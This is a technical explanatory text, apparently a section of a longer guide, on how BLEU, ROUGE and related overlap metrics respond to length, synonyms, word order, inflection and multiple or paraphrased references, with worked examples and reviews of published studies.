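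Comparing outputs at matched lengths takes more work but gives a more direct answer. Researchers can ask every system for the same length, or sort the outputs into length bands and compare systems within each. They probably don't need new references for each length, since Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* that existing benchmarks may work for summaries of varying lengths. Cutting outputs to a common length is easier, but it penalizes any text that puts its main point at the end. The unmatched scores are also worth reporting, because a system that says the same thing in half the words may be the better one.

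When references are only a few words long, recall is the first overlap score to check. Santilli's team found that ROUGE-L agreed with human labels much better when they required every reference word to appear in order than when they used any of the F1 thresholds they tried. This rule is easy to game, since "1811, 1812 or 1813" and "not 1813" both have a recall of 1 against "1813". An LLM judge can catch such answers, but it can also have length biases. Adding words never lowers recall, so for summaries and other long texts, recall is useful only for comparing outputs of matched length.

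Recall also helps explain a drop in F1. If average recall on one-word references stays at 1 while F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.33, the answers still contain the right word but have grown from about two words to about five.

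## Measuring what synonyms and changed word order cost

The effects of text length follow from how the scores are calculated, but a lower score for a synonym or a moved phrase is justified only if the new wording is worse. Anyone can test how such changes affect a metric by editing a reference and scoring the edited version against the original. The editor knows whether each change kept the meaning, and so which drops in score are justified.

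### Five synonyms in twenty words

Take this reference, which has 20 words, all different: "The dentist keeps several toys in her office because during a lengthy wait for treatment small children often feel scared." Each of the following versions replaces five words:

- "The dentist keeps *some* toys in her *surgery* because during a *long* wait for treatment *young* children often feel *frightened*."
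- "The dentist keeps several toys in her office because during a lengthy wait for treatment *young kids frequently get frightened*."

Both versions keep 75% of the words. The first changes every fourth word, so it never has four matching words in a row. The second changes only the last five words, so it has 15 matching words in a row.

| Position of the five synonyms | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | BLEU-4 |
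|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth word | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, pooled over many sentences | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Together at the end | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The zero score is an extreme case, because only 56 of the 15,504 ways to choose five words out of 20 break every 4-gram. Exponential smoothing raises the zero score to 0.24. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are 0.75 for both versions, because neither depends on whether the matching words are adjacent.

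If "several" becomes "no", the sentence means that the dentist keeps no toys, but BLEU-4 is still 0.86. This one false word lowers the score less than five good synonyms do, wherever the synonyms are.

On every metric that matches whole words, wrong words in the same five places lower the score exactly as much as the synonyms do. An example is "The dentist keeps *stolen* toys in her *handbag* because during a *silent* wait for treatment *French* children often feel *sleepy*."

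### The same words in another order

Changes in word order are easier to see in a shorter sentence, so the next table uses the reference "tomorrow if it rains we will stay home", which has eight words, none repeated.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if it rains we will stay home tomorrow | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| we will stay home tomorrow if it rains | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
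| tomorrow if it rains will we stay home | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The first candidate moves one word to the end, and the second swaps the two halves. Both are good English and mean the same as the reference. Each creates one new pair of adjacent words. This pair lowers the score more in the middle of the sentence, where three 4-grams contain it, than near the end, where only one does.

The third candidate swaps two neighbouring words, which makes the sentence ungrammatical. The swap creates three new pairs of adjacent words, so BLEU-4 gives this candidate the lowest score, as it should. ROUGE-L scores it the same as the first candidate and much higher than the second, because ROUGE-L measures how many words stay in sequence, and the swap takes only one word out of sequence.

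Overlap metrics can also be far too generous about word order. Against the reference "the dog bit the man", the candidate "the man bit the dog" has all five words, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.0. Three of its four bigrams ("the man", "bit the" and "the dog") are also in the reference, so its ROUGE-2 is 0.75. A correct passive sentence does worse on every count:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4, exponential smoothing |
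|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| the man was bitten by the dog | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Without smoothing, both candidates have a BLEU-4 of 0, because neither shares a trigram with the reference.

### How many texts get the same score

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued in 2006 that BLEU allows far more variation than any reader would accept. Their argument starts from the bigrams that don't match. A candidate of k tokens has k − 1 bigrams. If b of them match, the other k − 1 − b don't, and cutting the text at each of those leaves k − b pieces. Every matching n-gram lies inside one piece, so the pieces can go in any order without losing a match. The number of possible orders is

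$$(k-b)!=(k-b)\times(k-b-1)\times\dots\times 2\times 1$$

Their example is a garbled machine translation about a man named Orejuela being flown to Miami. It has 18 tokens, including punctuation, and four references. Fifteen tokens match, along with 10 of the 17 bigrams, 5 of the 16 trigrams and 3 of the 15 4-grams. The nearest reference also has 18 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU-4 is 0.42. Cutting at the seven mismatched bigrams gives eight pieces:

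1. appeared calm
2. when
3. he was
4. taken
5. to the American plane
6. a comma
7. which will
8. to Miami, Florida, with the final full stop

Eight pieces have 8! = 40,320 orders, the figure Callison-Burch and colleagues give. No order scores lower than the original, but they acknowledge in a footnote that some score higher. If piece 7 follows piece 5, the text contains "American plane which will", which is in one of the references. If piece 5 or piece 8 follows piece 3, it contains "was to", which is in another. At least one of these extra matches occurs in 13,680 orders, and the other 26,640 have exactly the original score. The highest score is 0.54, for orders such as "when taken, he was to the American plane which will appeared calm to Miami, Florida."

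The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of pieces. Some sentences from the system with the second-highest BLEU score in a 2005 NIST evaluation had more than 10⁷³ orders, which requires at least 55 pieces.

Callison-Burch and colleagues found that the references are a second source of variation, because a candidate can take its matches from anywhere in the four references. They assembled one that begins "was being led to the calm as he was would take". It matches as many n-grams of each length as the original translation. As printed, it is one token shorter, which raises its precisions but adds a small brevity penalty. These effects nearly cancel, so its BLEU-4 is 0.420, compared with 0.418 for the original. They point out that any other unmatched words would score the same, such as "black" and "helicopters" in place of "when" and "taken".

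This result has the same cause as the seemingly opposite one in the dentist example, where BLEU scored a good paraphrase too low. An exact copy of the reference is a single piece, so it has only one order. Every synonym breaks the text into more pieces, which lowers the score, but the order of those pieces doesn't affect it. The version with a synonym at every fourth word has ten pieces, which can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. One of them is "toys in her long the dentist keeps frightened wait for treatment because during a surgery some children often feel young", which gets the same score as the sensible paraphrase. BLEU therefore heavily penalizes departures from the reference's wording without distinguishing good ones from bad ones.

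The permutation count doesn't show how often this matters in practice, because few systems would write most of those 40,320 sentences, and current language models almost never produce scrambled text. Two real translations from the same 2005 evaluation are better evidence. In the reference translation, Iran had announced that its foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq.

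| | Translation 1 | Translation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams to 4-grams | 27, 20, 15, 10 | 24, 19, 15, 12 |
| BLEU-4 before any brevity penalty | about 0.59 | about 0.57 |
| Adequacy, two judges, out of 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Fluency, two judges, out of 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |

Translation 1 leaves out that Kharazi will stay away. Translation 2 includes this, but it uses "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott" and "interfering" where the reference has "meddling". Translation 2 came from the entry that the human judges ranked first and BLEU ranked sixth.

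### Testing metrics on thousands of edits

A few invented sentences can show that a fault exists but not how common it is, so Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built a large test, *DEMETR*. They started with 1,000 sentences of 15 to 25 words in ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate, and corrected any serious errors. They then edited each translation in up to 35 ways, for example by swapping two words, changing a number or removing the subject. All but one of the edits make the translation worse. The exception replaces it with the reference translation, to check the top of each metric's scale.

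A metric passes a pair if it scores the original translation above the damaged one. A tie counts as a failure. The table gives the share of pairs that BLEU, ROUGE-2 and the character-based chrF each pass.

| Edit | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last word | 93.2% | 99.7% | 89.9% |
| Remove a prepositional phrase | 79.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Leave one word untranslated | 73.1% | 68.4% | 95.2% |
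| Replace a word with one that is too general | 69.5% | 63.3% | 89.7% |
| Average over all damaging edits | 78.7% | 66.6% | 87.5% |

Most of the metrics that use neural networks passed on about 95% of the pairs or more.

BLEU detects a repeated word much more often than a replaced one. An extra word usually lowers the precision at every n-gram order. BLEU probably misses the repetition when the translation is shorter than its reference, because the extra word then also reduces the brevity penalty. A replaced word lowers the score only if the original word matched the reference. In one of the edits, "religious ceremonies" becomes "religious activities". If the reference has "religious services", neither noun matches and the scores tie. The 69.5% is therefore probably close to the share of cases in which the more precise word was in the reference.

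BLEU passes the test on 80.3% of the edits that Karpinska and colleagues class as critical and 72.5% of the minor ones. For ROUGE-2, the figures are 76.9% and 47.1%. ROUGE-2's low figure for minor edits is partly harmless, because the usual ROUGE program ignores capitals and punctuation, and five of the edit types change nothing else.

DEMETR contains no harmless edits, so it can't show whether a metric wrongly penalizes synonyms. A metric that lowered the score for every change would pass on 100% of the pairs. When scoring single sentences, BLEU nearly always penalized the comma splits in Dahan and colleagues' test, which were meant to be harmless. A useful test therefore needs both harmless and harmful edits. For each reference, an editor writes one version of each kind, changing about the same number of words in both, and counts how often the harmless version scores higher.

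Wang, Chen and Ataman (2023), in *Delving into Evaluation Metrics for Generation*, came closer to testing harmless changes. They scored pairs of sentences with the same meaning against each other in 71 languages, using sentences that volunteers had contributed to Tatoeba, an online collection of translations. A perfect metric of meaning would give every true paraphrase a score near 1, but the average BLEU score was 0.29 for Indo-European languages, 0.23 for Turkic and Uralic languages, and 0.14 for Japanese.

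These figures probably overstate how much BLEU penalizes paraphrases. An automatic method matched the pairs, and checks found that only 50–75% of its matches were correct. Tatoeba sentences also tend to be short, so zero counts may account for some of the low scores. And Wang and colleagues did not score unrelated sentences for comparison. If sentences with different meanings scored 0.02 on BLEU and 0.85 on BERTScore, a neural metric, a BLEU score of 0.29 would still be useful and the average BERTScore of 0.87 would not.

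### Languages with freer word order

English relies on word order to show who did what, so a metric that penalizes changes of order will sometimes be right. German also uses case endings, which leaves writers freer to move phrases around. "Der Mann biss den Hund" and "Den Hund biss der Mann" both mean "the man bit the dog", though the second puts more emphasis on the dog. With the first as the reference:

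| Candidate | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Den Hund biss der Mann | The man bit the dog | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Der Hund biss den Mann | The dog bit the man | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

ROUGE-2 scores the correct sentence higher than the wrong one here, while ROUGE-L does the opposite. ROUGE-2 does better because each article stays with its noun when a German phrase moves.

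*Correlating Human and Automatic Evaluation of a German Surface Realiser* (Cahill, 2009) tested metrics on a program that turns a grammatical analysis back into a German sentence. The analysis largely fixes the vocabulary, so the program mostly chooses word order, and almost all of its output is grammatical. In one experiment, 24 native speakers rated how natural 52 of its sentences sounded. The correlation with these ratings was only 0.095 for BLEU and 0.207 for ROUGE-L, and neither was statistically significant. The corresponding figure for fluency in Espinosa and colleagues' English study was 0.62.

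Word order could explain the difference between the two studies, but so could the range of sentence quality. The English sentences came from several programs and varied widely in quality. The German ones all came from one program and had an average rating of 3.92 out of 5, and a correlation is usually weaker when the ratings cover a narrow range. With only 52 sentences, a correlation of 0.095 is also compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.4.

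In the other experiment, people ranked three versions of each of 44 German sentences, and BLEU's correlation with the ranks was −0.615. Rank 1 was the best, so a negative value means agreement. Cahill attributes the contrast to the task, since ranking versions of a sentence is easier than giving one an absolute score. But one of the three versions was the original sentence, which was also the reference. Its BLEU score was automatically a perfect 1.0, and people usually ranked it first, which must account for part of the agreement. The German evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that BLEU scores did not show which of several grammatical word orders sounded more natural.

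### Languages with rich inflection

In an inflected language, one wrong ending stops the whole word from matching. The Turkish word "evlerimizde" means "in our houses", and the ending that means "our" is part of the word. If a system writes "in your houses" instead, an English candidate loses one of three word matches, but a Turkish one loses its only match. Linguists call Turkish *agglutinative* because its words are chains of parts with clear boundaries. In a *fusional* language, one ending can have several meanings, such as the "-ó" in Spanish "habló", which marks both the past tense and the third person singular. Arabic and Hebrew are highly fusional. In *isolating* languages such as Chinese and Yoruba, words typically have only one part.

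*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared metrics with human ratings in eight languages from these groups. For each language, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarized about 400 news articles. To widen the range of quality, the researchers damaged a third of the summaries, for example by swapping names or reducing words to their dictionary forms. Native speakers then rated coherence and completeness from 1 to 4, giving about 20,000 ratings in total.

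The table gives the correlation between ROUGE-L and coherence for each language. The last two columns give the same correlation after splitting words into common fragments with a multilingual language model's tokenizer, and after *lemmatizing* the texts (reducing every word to its dictionary form).

| Language | Type | Ordinary words | Fragments | Lemmatized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Isolating | 0.10 | −0.05 | – |
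| Yoruba | Isolating | 0.14 | 0.10 | – |
| Japanese | Agglutinative | 0.23 | 0.30 | – |
| Turkish | Agglutinative | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Spanish | Slightly fusional | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Ukrainian | Slightly fusional | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Arabic | Highly fusional | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Hebrew | Highly fusional | −0.26 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Mondshine and colleagues conclude that n-gram metrics suit fusional languages poorly and that better tokenization can turn a negative correlation positive. They report a ROUGE-L correlation of −0.23 for highly fusional languages as a group, but the negative correlation comes entirely from Hebrew, as does nearly all the improvement. In Arabic, splitting words into fragments raised the correlation only from 0.06 to 0.09.

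The combined figures for Hebrew and Arabic are also doubtful. The study reports a mean coherence rating of 3.8 for the Hebrew summaries, with a standard deviation of 1.1. On a scale from 1 to 4, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.8 with that mean, so the Hebrew ratings probably used a different scale. That would not affect the correlation within Hebrew, but it would distort any figure that pools the two languages. With fragments, for instance, the combined correlation is 0.08, lower than for either language alone.

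Inflection alone doesn't explain the negative Hebrew result either. If a metric misses matches at random, its correlation should fall towards zero, but a negative correlation means that better summaries shared fewer words with the references. The paper mentions that some ROUGE programs filter out characters in non-Latin scripts. If that happened here, changing the tokenizer would help for reasons unrelated to grammar. But chrF, which doesn't use word boundaries in the same way, also correlated negatively with coherence in Hebrew (−0.21).

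Surprisingly, Turkish has the highest correlation with ordinary words, even though it has some of the longest chains of endings. The artificial damage may be part of the reason. Reducing Turkish words to their dictionary forms changes many of them, which makes a summary both incoherent and easy for ROUGE to penalize. The correlation with completeness, which this damage affects less, was only 0.09. Japanese has the second-highest figure, but it is based on just 188 ratings.

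Rich inflection clearly reduces n-gram matches, but these results don't support a rule that n-gram metrics work worse the more a language inflects its words. English wasn't in the study, so the results also can't show that other languages fare worse than English. A researcher who works with an inflected language can instead run the edit test by changing one ending in a reference, measuring how much the score falls, and repeating the test with the words lemmatized or split into fragments. Lemmatizing hides real grammatical errors, so the test should also include a harmful edit to an ending.

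### When a synonym deserves a lower score

All of these tests depend on the editor's judgement that a change is harmless. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, give good reasons to doubt it. They argue that absolute synonyms, which could replace each other in any context without changing anything, are very rare if they exist at all. What dictionaries list as synonyms are usually near-synonyms, and they differ in several ways:

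| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | A "lie" is meant to deceive, while an "untruth" may come from ignorance |
| Style | "Inebriated" is formal and "drunk" is less so |
| Attitude | "Skinny" is unkind, "thin" is neutral and "slim" is a compliment |
| Usual company | People face a "daunting task" but not a "daunting job" |

The dentist example has the same weakness. "Kids" is less formal than "children", and a dentist's "surgery" is British English. In a leaflet for American patients, an editor would change "surgery" back to "office", so the lower score would be partly justified.

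This is a sound objection to treating every lost match as an error by the metric, but it doesn't justify the size of the penalty. If the reference contains "error", replacing it with "mistake", "blunder" or "banana" lowers the score by the same amount. A metric that accounted for nuance would deduct a little for "mistake", more for "blunder" and most for "banana".

The reference may not have the best word. Edmonds and Hirst discuss the French word "bévue", which could be translated as "error", "mistake", "blunder" or "slip", depending on the context. Each option leaves out some shade of meaning or adds an unwanted one. "Error" is a reasonable choice for the reference, but a system that writes "blunder" may be closer to the original. The German "Wald" covers both forests and some smaller areas that English speakers would call woods, so a candidate that says "woods" can lose points against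 a reference that says "forest", even when "woods" is more accurate.

Whether a synonym counts as harmless in an edit test therefore depends on the text's purpose. In a contract, replacing "tenant" with "occupant" can change who has to pay, so it counts as harmful. In a summary of a news story about a flooded house, the same change would usually be harmless.

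## Adding references and paraphrases

A synonym goes unmatched only if the reference writer chose a different word. To reduce this problem, BLEU can compare each candidate with several references, so that a word missing from one can match in another. How much this helps depends on who wrote the extra references and on whether the score is for one sentence or a whole system.

### Combining two references

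Suppose a committee met on a Monday, and a system writes "the committee postponed the vote until the following day". Two people wrote references:

- A: "the committee decided to put off the vote until Tuesday morning"
- B: "panel members postponed voting until the following day"

| | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 5/9 | 5/9 | 8/9 |
| Order 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 6/8 |
| Order 3 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
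| Order 4 | 0/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Reference length used | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU-4, exponential smoothing | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The ninth word fails to match because of clipping: the candidate contains "the" three times, but neither reference contains it more than twice.

Adding reference B removes the brevity penalty because B (eight tokens) is closer in length to the candidate (nine) than reference A is (eleven). Papineni and colleagues wanted a candidate to receive no penalty if it matched the length of any of its references. For example, a 12-word candidate with references of 12, 15 and 17 words is not penalized.

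An extra reference can occasionally lower a BLEU score, even though it never lowers the n-gram precisions, because the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate. A ten-token candidate receives no penalty against an eight-token reference. Adding an eleven-token reference, which is closer in length, brings a penalty factor of e^(1 − 11/10), or about 0.90.

ROUGE programs differ in how they handle multiple references. Lin's formula pools the references' counts. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes taking the highest or the average of the scores against each reference instead. A candidate identical to reference B has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1 if the program takes the highest score, 0.59 if it takes the average and 0.53 if it uses Lin's formula.

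### Different numbers of references

Papineni and colleagues gave the same human translation of about 500 sentences a BLEU score of 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, a rise of 35%. That increase of 0.09 is larger than the gap between the two human translators in their study and almost as large as the best machine's score. A BLEU score of 0.35 against four references may therefore indicate a worse translation than 0.30 against one.

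The same problem can arise within one study. To estimate how well a person would score, researchers often score each reference against the others. If there are five references, each human text is scored against four, while the machine's text is scored against all five. A fair comparison also leaves out one reference when scoring the machine's text.

Using fewer references does not necessarily change which system scores highest. Papineni and colleagues also picked one of four references at random for each of their 40 news stories, and their five systems stayed in the same order. They concluded that one reference per sentence could be enough for a large test set, as long as the references did not all come from the same translator. But the five systems included human translators, who scored far above the machines, so much of the order was unlikely to change.

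In summarization, how BLEU and ROUGE rank systems can depend on which references are chosen. Casola and colleagues ranked 20 summarizers on 100 news articles, each with 11 human summaries. They repeated the ranking 100 times, drawing references at random for each article, and measured how well the rankings agreed. With one reference per article, the BLEU and ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. When ROUGE took the highest score over the references, it needed five to ten of them to be as stable as the neural metric BERTScore was with one. Averaging over the references made ROUGE more stable, and with more than three references, averaged ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore.

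Some of this instability is harmless, since systems of nearly equal quality should swap places from one set of references to the next. Stability also doesn't prove accuracy, because a metric that ranked systems by output length would be perfectly stable. But if a system has a small ROUGE lead with one reference per article, another writer's summaries might have reversed it.

### How many correct versions a sentence has

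Suppose every second word of a 20-word sentence has two acceptable options, which can be used in any combination. The sentence then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, correct versions. An n-gram metric matches short word sequences, so the references don't have to include every version. Two references that use opposite options at every point contain every acceptable word and bigram. But each 4-gram includes two of the variable words, so it has four correct forms, and the two references contain only two of them. Over many correct candidates with randomly chosen options, pooled BLEU-4 would be 0.43 with one reference and 0.78 with these two. Four references that together contain all four forms of every 4-gram would raise it to 1.

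Real translators don't coordinate their choices like this, and they also restructure whole sentences. In *Paraphrasing for Automatic Evaluation*, Kauchak and Barzilay (2006) compared 10,728 pairs of human translations, where both translations in a pair came from the same sentence. Only 21 pairs were identical, and 60% differed in at least 11 words.

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to write down every correct translation of a sentence. Their annotators worked upwards from short phrases. Given the Spanish for "the Italian prime minister", an annotator would list alternatives such as "prime minister", "PM" and "premier", store the list as a unit, and then combine it with other units in patterns such as "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy". The result is a network in which every path is a translation. The annotators did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese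 sentences, averaging 24 words.

A single annotator's network had a median of 100,000 to 8 billion paths, depending on the language and on what the annotator started from. When the researchers merged all the annotators' networks, the median was 210 billion for Arabic and 850 billion for Chinese. But the networks often lacked translations that other people had written independently. To turn one of these missing translations into the nearest path, an editor would have to change 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, or about five and eight words in a sentence of average length. About half of these edits involved small words such as "the" and "of", obvious alternatives that the annotators had missed, or spelling.

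The HyTER score is the smallest number of edits needed to turn a candidate into some path in the network, divided by the length of that path. Dreyer and Marcu compared it with HTER, which measures how much a person edits the machine's output to correct it. The table gives each metric's correlation with HTER for texts of different lengths, all drawn from the same 82 sentences.

| Source language | Sentences per text | BLEU, 1 reference | BLEU, 4 references | HyTER |
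|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Arabic | 8 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 64 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | 8 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 64 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Three extra references make a large difference for single sentences but almost none for texts of 64 sentences, where chance differences in wording average out. For single Arabic sentences, scores from four ordinary references agreed with HTER slightly better than HyTER did with a network of billions of references, even though HyTER and HTER both count edits and should agree more easily. The networks took two or three annotators a total of 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence, so few projects could build them.

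### Paraphrasing references automatically

A program can also rewrite the references. Kauchak and Barzilay changed each reference to bring it closer to the candidate, but only where the new word fitted:

1. Find the words in the reference and the candidate that have no match in the other text.
2. Keep the pairs that WordNet, a lexical database of English, lists as synonyms.
3. For each candidate word, train a classifier on newspaper sentences that contain the word and an equal number that don't, so that it learns which neighbouring words the word usually has.
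4. Put the word into the reference if the classifier accepts it there.

In one reference, "difficult to believe" became "hard to believe" because the candidate contained "hard". WordNet also lists "home" and "place" as synonyms, but the classifier rejected changing "far from home" to "far from place".

The test used ten Chinese-to-English systems and texts of 300 segments each. Adding paraphrases raised BLEU's correlation with human adequacy ratings from 0.9657 to 0.9677 with one reference and from 0.9743 to 0.9764 with two. The correlation rose in all ten repetitions of the test, but adding a second human reference raised it about four times as much. The baseline correlation was already high, which left little room for improvement, and individual synonyms matter least in texts this long.

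The accuracy of the substitutions mattered more than their number. The method made 742 substitutions, and two judges considered about 75% of them correct. Another method, which treated words as synonyms if they occurred in similar contexts, made 2,080, but only about 30% were correct, and the correlation fell slightly below that of ordinary BLEU. Even with the first method, about one substitution in four gives a system credit for a wrong word.

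Neural models can rewrite entire sentences instead of single words. Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, trained such models on about 19 million pairs of English sentences. To get varied output, they sorted the training sentences into 256 clusters by meaning or by grammatical structure, and put the cluster's code in front of each target sentence. The models learned to begin with a code and then write a sentence of that kind. For each reference, the models wrote one paraphrase for each of the most probable codes.

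They added the paraphrases to the original references and scored translations into English from seven languages. Five paraphrases per reference raised the average BLEU score from 29.8 to between 37 and 38, and raised its average correlation with human ratings of systems by 0.020. One paraphrase raised the correlation by 0.017, and 10 or 20 did no better than five. In a control experiment with random codes, the model wrote almost the same paraphrase five times and the gain was still 0.017, so most of the benefit came from having any second version at all. The best metric for each language had a correlation that was on average 0.079 higher than that of single-reference BLEU.

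Paraphrases written by people did not work much better than those generated by models. Two native speakers wrote five paraphrases for each of 500 German-to-English references, making them as different as possible. Bawden and colleagues then compared pairs of translations of the same sentence. The new references changed which translation scored higher in a way that agreed with human ratings in 8.30% of comparisons and contradicted them in 6.46%. New references contain n-grams that bad translations also use, and BLEU counts a match in a bad translation the same as one in a good translation. A candidate can also combine fragments from different references, as Callison-Burch and colleagues had shown.

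### Replacing the reference instead of adding to it

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that the references' style was the problem. Human translators tend to follow the source text's word order and sentence structure, producing a style linguists call *translationese*. A system that translates phrase by phrase will match such references better, and so score higher, than one that writes more natural German.

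To test this, they paid linguists to paraphrase the German references for 1,997 English news sentences from WMT 2019. In a trial of 100 sentences the linguists made only small changes, so the researchers told them to change as much as possible without altering the meaning. The linguists were to read the sentence several times, note the key ideas, write a new version without looking at the original, and rework any phrases that were still similar. The researchers suggested starting at a different point in the sentence, changing its structure and using many synonyms. One headline about church bells falling silent "as churches in Harlem struggle" became a sentence in which the churches' problems silence the bells.

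The table shows the seven systems that people rated highest, with their BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Micr.sd | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Micr.dl | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
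| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

BLEU fell by two thirds with the paraphrased reference, but its ranking of the systems moved closer to the human ratings. The system that people liked best came sixth of the seven with the original reference, while the order with the paraphrased one matches the human ratings apart from two ties. Over all 22 systems, Kendall's τ rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which corresponds to about eight more of the 231 pairs in the right order. On the 2018 data, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

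The scores fell because stock phrases no longer matched. The 4-gram that the best system matched most often was the German for ", he said." with ordinary references (28 matches) and "Wheeling, West Virginia" with the paraphrased ones (three matches). The remaining matches were fewer but more closely related to the meaning of the sentences.

Freitag and colleagues also compared three of their own systems. One learned only from human translations. The other two also used German text that had no human translation. One of these trained on machine translations of that text into English (*back-translation*), and the other rewrote its own output to sound more natural (*post-editing*).

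| | Translations only | Post-editing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adequacy rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

The worst system ranked first with the original reference, almost five points ahead of a better one. All three systems ranked in the right order with the paraphrased reference. Differences of 0.2 are too small to trust on their own, so the disappearance of the large, wrong difference is more convincing than the new order.

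Adding references in the usual way did not have this effect. The researchers bought a second ordinary translation, and τ was 0.75 with both translations, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 with each alone. Two translators who both follow the English sentence structure share the same bias. Two paraphrased references together did no better than the better one alone, at 0.79. When the researchers pooled all four references, τ fell back to 0.75. Most n-grams that matched the paraphrases also matched the ordinary translations, so adding the paraphrases hardly changed the counts, and stock phrases once again counted as matches. This may also explain why Bawden and colleagues gained so little, since they always kept the original reference.

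All of this evidence comes from English-to-German news, which is its main limitation. Raters also gave the paraphrases a slightly lower adequacy score than the translations they were based on (81.8 against 85.3). The researchers suspect this is because a translation is harder to check when its structure departs from the source's. Even so, scoring against the paraphrases gave better system rankings.

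### References written by language models

Large language models have made extra references easy to produce. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference in ten ways. Each rewrite had its own instruction, such as to change the sentence structure, the voice or the level of formality. They scored each candidate separately against the original and the ten rewrites, and kept the highest score. In their example, a correct translation about apples and bananas scores 0.014 on BLEU against the original reference alone and 0.251 with three rewrites added.

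The table gives the share of WMT 2022 system pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as expert raters did. BLEURT is a neural metric trained on human ratings.

| Metric | Original reference | With ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| chrF | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| BERTScore | 77.4% | 82.1% |
| BLEURT | 84.7% | 84.7% |

With ten rewrites, BLEU was about as accurate as BERTScore with none. For single sentences translated from Chinese, BLEU's τ rose from 0.145 to 0.194. It rose less, to 0.188, with BLEU's own method of combining references, and only to 0.166 when the researchers averaged the scores. Averaging lowers a candidate's score for each correct version it doesn't resemble.

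Some of the instructions risk changing a sentence's meaning by altering its tense or tone. A second GPT-3.5 model classified 94.6% of the rewrites as keeping the meaning, but a closely related model is not an independent check. Removing the other 5.4% made almost no difference to the results, probably because a wrong rewrite is seldom the closest match. Tang and colleagues suggest that more than about 20 references may not be worth generating.

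Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Multiple References Era*, had GPT-3.5 write 40 reference translations of each source sentence, optionally showing it the human reference. BLEU's accuracy on the same WMT data rose from 70.8% to 76.6%. A version of BLEU that counts fragments of words rose from 74.1% to 79.6%, and to 81.3% after they removed references that were too similar to the others. They also argue that using several references reduces the advantage of a model trained on the test set, because it has learned one particular wording.

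These gains are larger than Bawden and colleagues' 0.020. But pairwise accuracy and correlation are different measures, and the systems came from different years, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better paraphrasing.

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to open-ended questions. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and had several language models write reference answers. With five references, BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user preferred in 74.2% of cases. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user's preference in 65.1% of cases, and a neural model trained on human preferences matched it in 76.7%.

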